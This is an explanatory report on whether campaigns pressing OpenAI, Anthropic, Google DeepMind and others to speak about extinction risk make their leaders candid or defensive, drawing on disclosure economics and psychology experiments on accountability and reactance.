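# Does public pressure on AI companies to discuss catastrophic risk make them defensive?

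## The demand that AI leaders speak about extinction, and what defensiveness would mean

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Three companies feature most in the public argument about it: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose chief executive is Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is led by Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them.

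Several small campaign groups oppose these companies' work. PauseAI, which has branches in several countries, wants a halt to the development of more powerful systems. Stop AI opposes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Stop the AI Race organises marches in San Francisco. All of them run pressure campaigns, which are organised public actions (letters, protests, boycotts, shareholder votes) meant to make a company or executive, the campaign's target, say or do something. Much of what these groups want is public statements. They want executives to say openly that the technology could kill everyone, and to promise in public to stop if their rivals stop. Some observers expect this pressure to make executives say less, and others expect it to make them more candid. The two sides often have different demands in mind, and different ideas of what would count as a bad response.

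### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make the gravest concerns easier to voice, and to show people who held them how many others did too. They checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post announcing the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted Meta's absence.

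The same day, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) used the rest of its headline to ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy. If the sceptics are right that talk of extinction advertises the product's power, an executive gives up nothing by signing, and the signature is poor evidence of frankness.

The sentence also gives little detail. It names the risk but gives no probability or explanation of how extinction might happen, and it omits the fact that some of the signatories were building the technology. An executive can fully endorse it for years without saying anything further.

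### Three demands

Campaigners have asked for at least three different things, and a chief executive could grant any one of them and refuse the others.

The most modest demand is that leaders admit the risk. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did that in 2023, so they can only be asked to continue. Meta has yet to meet this demand. In July 2026 Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

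Campaigners also ask for a number or an argument, because "risk" can cover anything from one chance in a thousand to near certainty. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, objects to phrases such as "mitigate extreme risks" for this reason. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he writes that a speaker who uses them can pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday. A percentage would prevent this, though Soares has limited patience for percentages. He thinks people who argue over whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90% forget to mention that both figures would be an outrage. One participant answered that the difference matters a good deal. At 25%, he wrote, a badly designed stop would make many possible futures worse, so he could not honestly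 say "this should stop" without saying what kind of stop he meant. A number alone may therefore not be enough, because two people with the same estimate can want opposite policies, and listeners need to hear their arguments to understand why.

AI leaders are also asked to promise action. The promise that has drawn most attention is the conditional pause, under which a company would stop developing more powerful AI if all other major developers stopped too. Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, quotes the demand that marchers carried through San Francisco that July: every major lab's chief executive must "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major lab "credibly does the same". ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) The condition is there because the companies compete. A company that pauses alone loses ground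 to the others and may not slow the race, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as the common view among the people building the technology. A conditional promise doesn't require a company to stop until all the others have, so it is hard for an executive to cite competition as a reason to refuse, although he can still say that nobody knows how to verify that a rival has stopped.

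Anthropic's research institute wrote that if systems for verifying a slowdown existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sloan sees the spirit of the marchers' demand in that passage, "encumbered by a few extra clauses". Michael Trazzi, who organises the marches, disagrees, and points out in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that expecting to do something is not the same as committing to it. The number of leaders who have met the demand therefore depends on whether a stated expectation is enough.

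Other requests sound similar but differ in substance. When PauseAI's British branch and its allies marched in London in February 2026, they asked chief executives to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international rules, according to PauseAI (2026). An executive could do that without committing his own company to anything. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter signed by Amodei and more than a thousand people at AI companies, calls on governments and companies to build the ability to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but it does not call for a stop or a pause. Some critics see no need for any conditions on stopping. "They could just stop," the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the letter's signatories, which The Next Web quotes as a charge of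 bad faith.

An executive who meets one demand should therefore not expect criticism from people with a different demand to stop. In late November 2026, Amodei published an essay that again urged a slower AI race. As a first step, he offered to have Anthropic wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrected the 50 to 85, a much smaller slowdown.

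### Blunt speech and the goodwill of executives

Soares makes the best-known case for speaking plainly about the risk of extinction. People who fear extinction, he argues, tend to talk to politicians about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, because they assume the milder worry will be better received. He thinks that assumption is usually wrong and always harmful. The listener comes away worried about a side issue and may also sense that the speaker is holding something back. The courage he calls for is to name the danger plainly, which a speaker can do politely. He grants that a speaker who comes across as arrogant can provoke a backlash.

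Soares's evidence consists of anecdotes and a small informal trial. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where the other guests dared to say only that AI might help Iran build a nuclear weapon. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky also sent their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to potential endorsers before publication. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. A possible counterexample is California's SB 1047, a failed bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction. After the bill's defeat, one drafter concluded that it had already been slightly too controversial, while Soares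 concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He concedes that the episode fits both readings.

All of these listeners were bystanders, such as officials, generals and readers, with no product to defend. Soares reports very little about the people whom campaigns target, except that most of those who work in AI declined to comment on the book. He would like such a person to say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, and to admit that they are racing anyway because they believe rivals would do a worse job. Soares calls this statement courageous, though he considers taking part in the race a bit cowardly.

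The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, replying under the post, argued that plain talk about the risk is not enough. He wrote that campaigners should call the leaders, staff and investors of AI companies evil, shame and ostracise them, and later offer a way back to those who turn whistleblower. He reasoned that people judge other people, not abstract forces, and that campaigners who will not condemn those who endanger their children do not seem to believe in the danger. He cited the campaigns against slavery and landmines as precedents. When another commenter objected that this would close off communication and polarise the matter, Miller agreed, but said that a decade of open communication had not worked.

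The most developed reply came from a commenter who signs himself Knight. He argued that shame works on a captive audience, and that company leaders can simply ignore the people shaming them, much as meat-eaters ignore a militant vegan who calls them murderers. He later added that most people cannot judge for themselves whether AI is dangerous, so they look to experts, as they looked to doctors on cigarettes and to climatologists on warming. The experts the public trusts on AI include leading AI scientists and even the heads of the companies. The case that AI is dangerous therefore gets part of its credibility from people Miller wants to stigmatise, and it would be weaker if they stopped vouching for the risk. If this goodwill objection is right, attacked executives should say less about the risk than they used to. Miller answered that polls already show majorities worried about AI, so the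 task is to let those people know they are in the majority.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, wrote in the discussion that he was among those the tactic was supposed to deter. "I doubt this tactic will be effective," he said, adding that the thread's comparisons with Nazi officials did not make him want to engage with the people drawing them. He also wrote that he took the risk from AI very seriously and had ordered Soares's book. Barak had an obvious interest in discouraging the tactic, and an online argument about Adolf Eichmann is weak evidence of how people would react to a march. Still, he described a refusal to talk to certain critics, with no change in what he was willing to say about the danger, and the goodwill objection treats the two as the same.

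Miller and Knight also want different things from the pressure. Knight wants executives to remain allies, so pressure that makes them hostile works against that goal. Miller wants the public to see AI companies as morally unacceptable, and an executive who lashes out may help with that as much as one who repents.

### Insiders and crowds

A similar disagreement over strategy divides the movement. For most of its history, it has played what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, calls an "inside game", with people taking safety jobs at the companies, advising governments and writing for think tanks. The article credits this approach with results including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and by the time of the article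 the EU was preparing to dilute and delay its act.

The alternative is to build a mass movement, with marches and hunger strikes outside company offices. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US came to it from environmental policy, where he told Transformer he learned not to trust an industry or let it set the narrative. He thinks too many people in AI safety still sort the companies into good guys and bad guys. PauseAI's organisers explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that they rally around a pause because a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", and because the belief that nobody can stop the race is one reason nobody tries.

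The writer Anton Leicht expects such a movement to fall into the hands of people with crude or misguided proposals, and to discredit sober organisations by associating them with "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that a radical wing can help moderates by raising an issue's prominence, as she believes the British road-blockers of Insulate Britain did for home insulation, or it can discredit everyone, particularly if someone turns violent. There is also disagreement about the message. A former member of PauseAI's staff, commenting under Soares's essay, had once hoped to recruit people over more immediate concerns and persuade them to care about extinction later. PauseAI got the organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group of artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but nobody took it up. He now thinks PauseAI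 should put extinction first in everything it does.

Insiders need executives to keep listening to them, while protesters can succeed without this if their crowd is large enough to influence politicians. So a finding that pressure makes executives defensive would count more against the insiders' strategy than against protest.

### Candour and four ways of avoiding it

In this report, a candid response is a public statement that names the risk, its size or uncertainty, and the speaker's own part in it. The 2023 statement meets one of these three conditions. A defensive response protects the person or company under pressure instead of addressing the point raised. Defensive responses take four forms. The replies in the table are invented answers to a reporter who asks the head of an AI company whether its systems could kill everyone.

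| Response | What it is | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Names the risk, its size or uncertainty, and the speaker's part in it | "Yes. I'd say one chance in ten, I could be badly wrong either way, and my company is bringing the day closer." |
| Withdrawal | Saying less in public about the risk than before | "I went into all that last year. Today I'd like to stick to what the new model does for hospitals." |
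| Denial | Rejecting the risk without meeting the argument for it | "No. That's a film plot, and serious engineers don't waste time on it." |
| Bolstering | Stating one's existing position more firmly when called to account for it | "We founded this company for safety, and after these protests I'm surer than ever that we should be the ones in front." |
| Retaliation | Imposing costs on critics, such as legal demands or attacks on their motives | "Ask who funds these people. Our lawyers already have." |

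Some cases will be hard to sort. Identifying withdrawal requires comparing an executive's statements with earlier ones, so a single interview is not enough. An executive who has never mentioned extinction is not withdrawing when he leaves it out. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible and explains where the argument for it goes wrong has answered the point, so his "no" is not a denial in this sense. Zuckerberg's remark about doom could be a denial or an answer, depending on the reasons he gives with it. An executive can also be candid without making a promise. He could give the first reply in the table and then flatly refuse a conditional pause.

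The more serious difficulty is that one company can do several of these things at once. Its chief executive can write essays while its lawyers write to critics, and its lobbyists may act independently of both. Even one person can do something close to this. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI was among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and oppose those who do not. In November 2026 he and Altman published an essay arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Spending money against candidates is not quite retaliation against campaigners, and Brockman may have changed his mind in the intervening fifteen months. But a single scale from open to defensive would offset the essay against the funding. Candour and retaliation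 need separate measurements, because a campaign could plausibly produce more of both.

### What it would take to show that pressure was the cause

Judging whether a campaign made a company's leaders more frank or more guarded requires a record of what they said before it began. AI executives were already outspoken, since three of the main targets had signed a statement about extinction before most of the protests took place. Continued frankness would therefore not show that the protests worked, and these executives could become somewhat less frank and still be more outspoken than the heads of most industries.

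One also needs a comparison with similar companies that nobody targeted, but there are few. Marchers in 2026 went to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and executives at a company not yet targeted can read about the others and adjust what they say in advance. Meta might serve as a partial comparison because it has drawn less of this attention, but its leaders were missing from the 2023 statement, so they already differed from the other companies' leaders before any of the marches.

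AI leaders may also speak about catastrophic risk for reasons other than public pressure. On 30 November 2026 Amodei called for the American government to have the power to halt dangerous AI development temporarily, and Altman and Brockman published their essay hours later. Campaigners may have had some influence, but *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times mentions several other possible causes. Anthropic had listed on the stock market two weeks before, Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, public anxiety about security and jobs was growing, and the technology had become more alarming. The last of these is the hardest to separate from the effect of pressure, because a frightening advance can prompt both protests and statements from executives in the same month, even if the executives pay no attention to the protests. One of Soares's critics made much the same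 argument about Washington, where he thought politicians had become receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023.

Executives may also be silent for reasons unrelated to public pressure. Lawyers commonly tell them to say little in the weeks around a share sale, and an observer who noticed only a protest outside the company could easily mistake their silence for a defensive reaction to it.

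## Economic models of why a company speaks or stays silent

Economists have long studied a simpler situation than a chief executive facing protesters, in which a seller knows something about his goods that buyers don't and decides how much to tell them. The seller in these models feels no anger or embarrassment and says whatever is most profitable, given what his audience will conclude from it. Pressure can silence even this seller, so an executive who says less after a campaign hasn't necessarily taken offence.

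### Why silence should give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a sealed box of apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller is not allowed to lie, but he can say nothing. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Since buyers assume the worst that his words allow, he does best to give the exact number.

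Economists call this result unravelling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains it with many companies. The company with the best news speaks up, so the audience thinks less of all the others. The company with the next-best news now looks worse than it is, so it speaks up too, and this continues until every company has disclosed. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

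If Grossman's result applied to AI companies, campaigners would have little need to press them to speak, because everyone would assume the worst when an executive refused to say how dangerous his systems were. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never see his customers again, the seller with the most reason to mislead. But it assumes that outsiders can check what the seller says, that saying it costs him nothing, and that the audience knows he knows the answer.

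The assumption that outsiders can check a company's claims doesn't hold for some statements about AI risk. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily confirm, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor, which is too vague to test. An executive's statement that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone is closer to the boast, because outsiders can't check the probability or whether the executive believes it. They could check a safety test or an incident report if the company opened its records. The models are therefore more useful for predicting whether a company will publish unfavorable facts than whether its leader will voice a pessimistic opinion.

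The audience also has limited attention. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only a few of the facts a salesman has, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he heard. He isn't fooled on average, but he never learns the details. A television interview with time for three questions works much the same way.

### When the audience can't tell what the company knows

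Audiences are rarely sure that an executive knows the answer to their question. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. The explanation associated with his paper is that investors can't be certain the manager has a forecast at all, so a silent manager gets the "benefit of doubt" (Duke University lecture notes, 2025).

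Grossman's apple example illustrates this, here with invented numbers. Suppose every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely, and there is only an even chance that the seller has counted them.

1. If buyers took silence to mean that he hadn't counted, they would pay for 50 apples, the average.
2. A seller who had counted and found fewer than 50 would then keep quiet and collect the price of 50.
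3. Buyers would realise this. Two-thirds of silent sellers would really not have counted, and the other third would be hiding boxes that hold 25 apples on average. So buyers would pay for about 42.
4. A seller with 45 apples would now do better to say so, which makes the remaining silent boxes slightly worse.

The process stops at about 41 apples. A seller who has counted five can stay silent and still get the price of 41, because buyers can't tell him apart from a seller who never counted. If the chance that he has counted rises to 90%, a silent seller gets the price of 24 apples, and at 99% he gets the price of nine. Silence becomes worthless only when buyers are certain that he has counted.

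Altman, Amodei and Hassabis can't plausibly claim never to have thought about extinction risk from AI, because they signed a statement about it in 2023. They can more easily claim ignorance about a particular model, such as whether it would help someone build a weapon, because outsiders often don't know which tests the company has run.

Critics can also weaken the excuse by finding things out for themselves. In Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), a manager who has kept quiet may speak up after investors learn bad news independently, to show that matters aren't as bad as they fear. Doing so reveals that he had been withholding information. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith's *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (2023) likewise finds that public information can lead managers to disclose more. So a campaign that makes facts public may get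 a response where a request for frankness would not.

Unravelling also fails when disclosure is expensive, even if everyone knows that the seller has counted. This point comes from a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia, according to the Duke notes. Suppose proving the number of apples costs as much as ten apples are worth. Sellers with fewer than 20 will then stay silent, and buyers will pay them for ten, the average of those boxes. A seller with 19 would keep only nine apples' worth after paying for the proof. His silence shows only that his news isn't good enough to justify the expense, not that it is terrible.

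### When punishing half-truths produces silence

The models above don't include activists. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) added one in *Greenwash* because they had noticed that activists seemed harder on companies that claimed to be virtuous than on those that didn't. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, for example, activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, while Exxon, long one of the loudest climate sceptics, attracted less attention.

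Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable facts and leaving out unfavourable ones. In one of their examples, the cruise line Royal Caribbean publicised its advanced wastewater systems although only three of its 26 ships had them. Everything the company said could be true and still mislead. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes companies doing this under pressure to report their environmental impacts.

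The model has a manager, investors and an activist. The company has two activities, and each turns out to be either an environmental success or a failure. A success is worth more to the company than a failure, and the game runs in three periods:

1. Everyone knows the chance that an activity will succeed, which Lyon and Maxwell call r. Investors value the company accordingly.
2. The manager may learn how each activity turned out. The chance that he does, for each one, is θ (theta). He then decides what to publish in order to make the company's value as high as possible. He can withhold facts but can't lie. If he announces a success without accounting for both activities, the activist investigates. With a certain probability the activist finds a failure that the manager knew about and hid, and runs a campaign that costs the company money.
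3. All the outcomes become public, and investors value the company correctly.

In this model, the activist punishes a company only for publicizing a success while hiding a failure. A company that admits the failure or says nothing is not punished. The threat therefore matters only when the manager knows of one success and one failure, because a manager with only good news would publish it anyway and one with only bad news would keep quiet.

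A manager who knows of one success and one failure can report both, neither, or only the success. To simplify, let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0. If he reports both, the company is worth 1. If he doesn't report an activity, investors know that he either hasn't learned its outcome or is hiding a failure, so they put the chance that it succeeded at g = r(1 − θ)/(1 − rθ). This is the benefit of the doubt, and if he reports neither activity, the company is worth 2g. If he reports only the success, the company is worth 1 + g minus the expected penalty, which is the cost of the activist's campaign multiplied by the chance that it happens.

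The table applies these formulas to three invented companies and assumes that investors expect a company with a mixed record to mention only its success.

| Company | r | θ | Reports only the success | Reports both | Says nothing | Effect of a heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reputation, patchy knowledge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.67 minus penalty | 1 | 1.33 | Silence |
| Good reputation, thorough knowledge | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.29 minus penalty | 1 | 0.57 | Full disclosure |
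| Middling reputation, patchy knowledge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 minus penalty | 1 | 0.67 | Full disclosure |

With no penalty, all three companies greenwash. Once the expected penalty reaches 1, the full difference between a success and a failure, none of them does. In between, companies near the turning points choose at random between two strategies. A company that stops greenwashing goes silent if silence is worth more than 1, which happens when its success rate, r, is greater than 1/(2 − θ). That threshold is two-thirds if the manager has an even chance of knowing each outcome, and about 91% if he has a 90% chance.

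A company with a good reputation gains little from announcing a success that everyone expected and loses a lot by admitting a failure, so it will "clam up", in Lyon and Maxwell's phrase, when half-truths become too risky. Admitting a failure does little damage to a company that people already distrust, because they had assumed the failure anyway, and a proven success helps it a lot. Lyon and Maxwell therefore advise activists who want more disclosure to target companies that are probably doing harm and know a good deal about it, because pressure works best on them.

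This is a problem for AI campaigners because the companies that talk most about safety may have the most to lose by admitting a failure. These companies also can't be sure what their systems will do, so people could take their silence for ignorance. The model fits AI only loosely, because it describes two separate activities that have already turned out well or badly, and extinction is not one of those. Still, it suggests that the same protest could make one AI company say more and another say less.

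Ignorance can be useful to a company. As θ approaches 1, companies with mixed records move towards full disclosure, because investors stop believing that the companies don't know their own records. But a manager with a failure to hide would rather not have a system for tracking environmental impacts, since having one makes his silence look suspicious. Lyon and Maxwell cite earlier research which found that many American companies declined to adopt a standard tracking system because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. They argue that governments may need to push companies to adopt such systems. Mandatory tests of AI models could have the same effect, because a company that has to run a test can't claim that it never checked.

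### An invented AI company under pressure

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist punishes only half-truths, but real campaigners can also attack a company for staying silent. An invented example shows how much this matters. An AI company can reassure the public, stay silent, or be fully candid about catastrophic risk. If it reassures the public, it gains 4 points, but it loses 10 if critics expose what it left out. Silence gains it nothing. Candour gains it 4 points in public trust but takes away 7 through lost business, legal risk and political trouble.

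| Situation | Reassurance | Silence | Candour | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of exposure | 2 | 0 | −3 | Reassurance |
| 60% chance of exposure | −2 | 0 | −3 | Silence |
| 80% chance of exposure, and silence costs 4 | −4 | −4 | −3 | Candour |

In the second situation, critics have become better at catching half-truths and the company has stopped talking. An observer might easily conclude that the executives had become defensive, when they have only noticed that reassurance no longer helps the company. Even if critics were certain to catch every omission, the executives still wouldn't be candid, because silence would be worth 0 and candour −3.

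In the third situation, the company becomes candid only because both the penalty for silence and the chance of exposure have changed. Suppose critics made the penalty for silence 4 but left the chance of exposure at 60%. Reassurance would be worth −2, candour −3 and silence −4, so the company would go back to reassuring people. With that penalty for silence, candour is the best choice only when the chance of exposure is above 70%. Campaigners who complain about every "no comment" but never check the answers they get should therefore expect reassurance rather than candour.

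A campaign can also undermine itself by punishing candour. Suppose an executive who admits the danger gets a fresh round of abuse for building the technology anyway, and this raises the penalty for candour from 7 to 9. Candour is now worth −5, less than either alternative in the third situation. Responses like Sinofsky's "They could just stop", aimed at people who had signed a letter about slowing down, could have this effect. Critics may be right that an admission isn't enough, but executives have less reason to make one if it brings as much anger as a denial.

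Public concern can increase what a company gains from reassuring people, as well as what it risks. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) models investors who favour environmentally friendly companies and penalise those found to have been involved in environmental controversies. Under certain conditions, companies still exaggerate how green they are, and they put more effort into it when investors care more about the environment. In the invented example, if worried customers made reassuring talk worth 8 instead of 4, the company would choose it again even with a 60% chance of exposure. A campaign that persuades the public to care about AI safety makes sounding safe more valuable to a company, so the campaign also needs to be good at finding out whether the company is safe.

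### Legal liability and pressure from the other side

Much of the cost of candour comes from legal risk, which doesn't depend on how campaigners behave. If a company's product later causes harm, people who sue can quote its chief executive to show that the company knew of the danger. This gives lawyers in any industry a reason to recommend silence. Suppose that legal risk makes up 4 of the 7 that candour costs in the example. Without it, candour would be worth 1, and at a 60% chance of exposure the company would speak frankly even if nobody punished silence. Campaigning for legal protection of candid statements might then achieve more than further protests.

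The law can also punish silence. Companies that sell shares to the public can be sued for leaving out serious risks, so an AI company's share-offering documents may differ from what its chief executive says on stage. But a legal duty to disclose can also make silence look reassuring. According to *No news is good news*, a model of disclosure under the threat of litigation, when investors expect companies to reveal bad news, they take silence as a good sign and reward it. A company that is hiding a risk and doesn't expect to be caught can therefore benefit from staying silent.

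Executives also face counter-pressure from people who want less talk of catastrophic risk. Investors may fear for their money, and officials may want a national industry that sounds confident. This makes candour riskier without making reassurance any riskier. If campaigners also get better at exposing half-truths, silence may be the only option that neither side punishes. The argument published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog applies to situations like this, where a company doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. An executive preparing to testify before a committee can't be sure whether a warning will please its members or alarm them, and saying little limits the damage either way.

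All these costs may be smaller for AI companies than in the example. If the 2023 statement was good marketing, as sceptics suspected, vague candour may bring in enough business to cover its costs. A more specific admission, such as that a product had failed a safety test, is harder to use as marketing.

### Emotion, conviction and staff

In these models, a company is a single calculating manager. Lyon and Maxwell's manager maximises the company's value, and their activist follows a fixed rule, although they acknowledge that real activists have many different motives. Neither side can learn from the other's behaviour or hold a grudge. The company can't retaliate against its critics or respond by changing its actions rather than its statements. Lyon and Maxwell left the choice of projects to later research.

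An executive's own beliefs about the risk could change the payoffs a good deal. One who believes that his technology might kill everyone may want to say so even at a loss, because he cares about the outcome or couldn't live with having kept quiet. Another may sincerely think the danger is negligible. Pressure that penalizes reassurance would then only stop him from saying what he believes, without making him more candid.

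Staff can also change a company's decision to speak or stay silent. Employees who worry about the risk can resign or talk to reporters, which makes half-truths more likely to be exposed. Silence may also hurt a company's efforts to recruit such people, even if the public hasn't noticed it. So many employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" that their employers could hardly treat the concern as coming only from outside. But staff who feel under attack may side with their leaders and make it harder for the company to be frank.

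Anger is the most serious omission for the question of defensiveness. In these models, a greater penalty for silence can only make silence less attractive, and an insult matters only if it harms the company's interests. But a chief executive who has just heard a crowd call him a murderer may refuse to talk even when talking would benefit the company.

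## Experiments on how people respond to criticism

Psychologists have studied the anger and pride that the economic models leave out. They usually criticise volunteers, or warn them that they will have to defend their opinions, and then record what they think, say or do. Some of these experiments support the view that pressure backfires. In others, criticism made people think harder, or made them behave better even though they were angry with the critic. Many of the volunteers were students, and none had staked a career on building powerful AI.

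### Before and after taking a position

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some participants anonymity and told the others they would have to justify their opinions in a taped conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Half of the participants wrote down their private thoughts before marking their opinions on a questionnaire, and half did so afterwards.

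Two coders then scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave a 1 to a participant who called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't see why anyone found this hard to understand. They gave a 3 to another who thought some crimes deserved the death penalty but worried about executing the innocent.

| Whom participants expected to face | Thoughts written before giving an opinion | Thoughts written after giving an opinion |
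|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who hadn't yet committed themselves thought in more complex ways when they expected to answer to someone whose views they didn't know. Those who had just given their opinions thought in simpler ways if they expected to answer to anyone. They looked for reasons why they were right and their critics wrong, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering. Commitment alone didn't make people's thinking simpler, since those with nobody to answer to scored about the same on complexity whether they wrote down their thoughts before or after giving their opinions.

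A chief executive who has raised billions to build AI clearly belongs in the right-hand column, with the people who had already given an opinion. Going by the experiment's results, a demand to justify himself should lead him to think of defences for his position. He is also far more committed than someone who has answered a questionnaire, so the effect might be stronger in him, although the experiment didn't vary how deeply people had committed themselves. The differences were small, at most a third of a point for the people who had already given an opinion. The scores were also based on private notes. Someone can think one-sidedly and still say something conciliatory to a critic, so the experiment shows less about bolstering in public than its terminology suggests.

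The left-hand column is more encouraging for campaigners. An executive committed to building AI may have no settled view on how to verify a pause or which test result should stop a release. If so, campaigners would get more careful answers by asking before the company announces a policy.

Protesters have a disadvantage, though, because everyone knows what they want. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants who knew their audience's views moved towards them, but only if they had time to think first. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, those with time to think averaged 5.5 when facing a liberal and 4.4 when facing a conservative, compared with 4.8 when facing nobody. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that some people who move towards an audience snap back once it has gone, which he called "elastic-band shifts". An executive who sounds worried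 at a safety conference and cheerful in front of investors would fit that description. Still, Tetlock and colleagues took the need for time to think as a sign that participants had tried to see the issue through the other person's eyes. A committee of legislators with mixed opinions is closer to an audience whose views are unknown than a crowd of protesters is.

Later research also found effects in both directions. Hall (2015) cites Lerner and Tetlock's review of many studies, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), for the finding that accountability can weaken or strengthen biases. A chapter from the National Academies lists some of the benefits of accountability, including closer attention to contrary evidence and probability estimates that better match how often things happen. It also lists harms, including greater defensiveness and a tendency to keep investing in a failure.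 The improvement in probability estimates is relevant to the demand that executives put a number on the risk, but researchers can score such estimates only on questions whose answers they eventually learn.

### Resistance to orders

Reactance is the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom. Someone who hears "you must stop" may get angry, think of counterarguments, belittle the speaker, or do the forbidden thing to prove they can. In theory, the urge is stronger when the person values the freedom more.

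*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Forceful wording was associated with more reactance (a correlation of 0.20) and more anger (0.21) than mild wording. Angrier people were less persuaded (−0.23).

These are weak relationships. A correlation of 0.20 means that wording accounts for about 4% of the differences in people's reactance. If wording affected persuasion only by making people angry, multiplying the two figures for anger would give an estimate of its total effect, a correlation of about −0.05. A researcher would need more than 3,000 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. The calculation is rough, partly because people who already disagree with a message may be angry for that reason, but it suggests that saying "must" instead of "should" makes campaigners only slightly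 less persuasive.

People may also differ widely around the average. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found that results varied considerably, in part with participants' age and gender. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* explains that the milder messages used words such as "could" and "consider", and that the number of forceful features in a message didn't predict how strongly people reacted. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) also linked features of environmental images, including the emotion on people's faces, to greater reactance and less persuasion in two experiments with 240 and 259 people. Political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version.

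A chief executive may value the freedom to decide what his company builds more than any other, so reactance theory predicts a stronger reaction from him than from the average participant reading health advice. But the theory predicts resistance to being told what to do, and some of the campaigners' demands would restrict him more than others. A promise to pause would limit his future choices, even if it depended on what his rivals did. Stating how likely he thinks disaster is would limit them much less. Reactance is therefore a better reason to expect him to refuse demands and attack critics than to expect him to stop talking about the risk.

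### Insiders and outsiders

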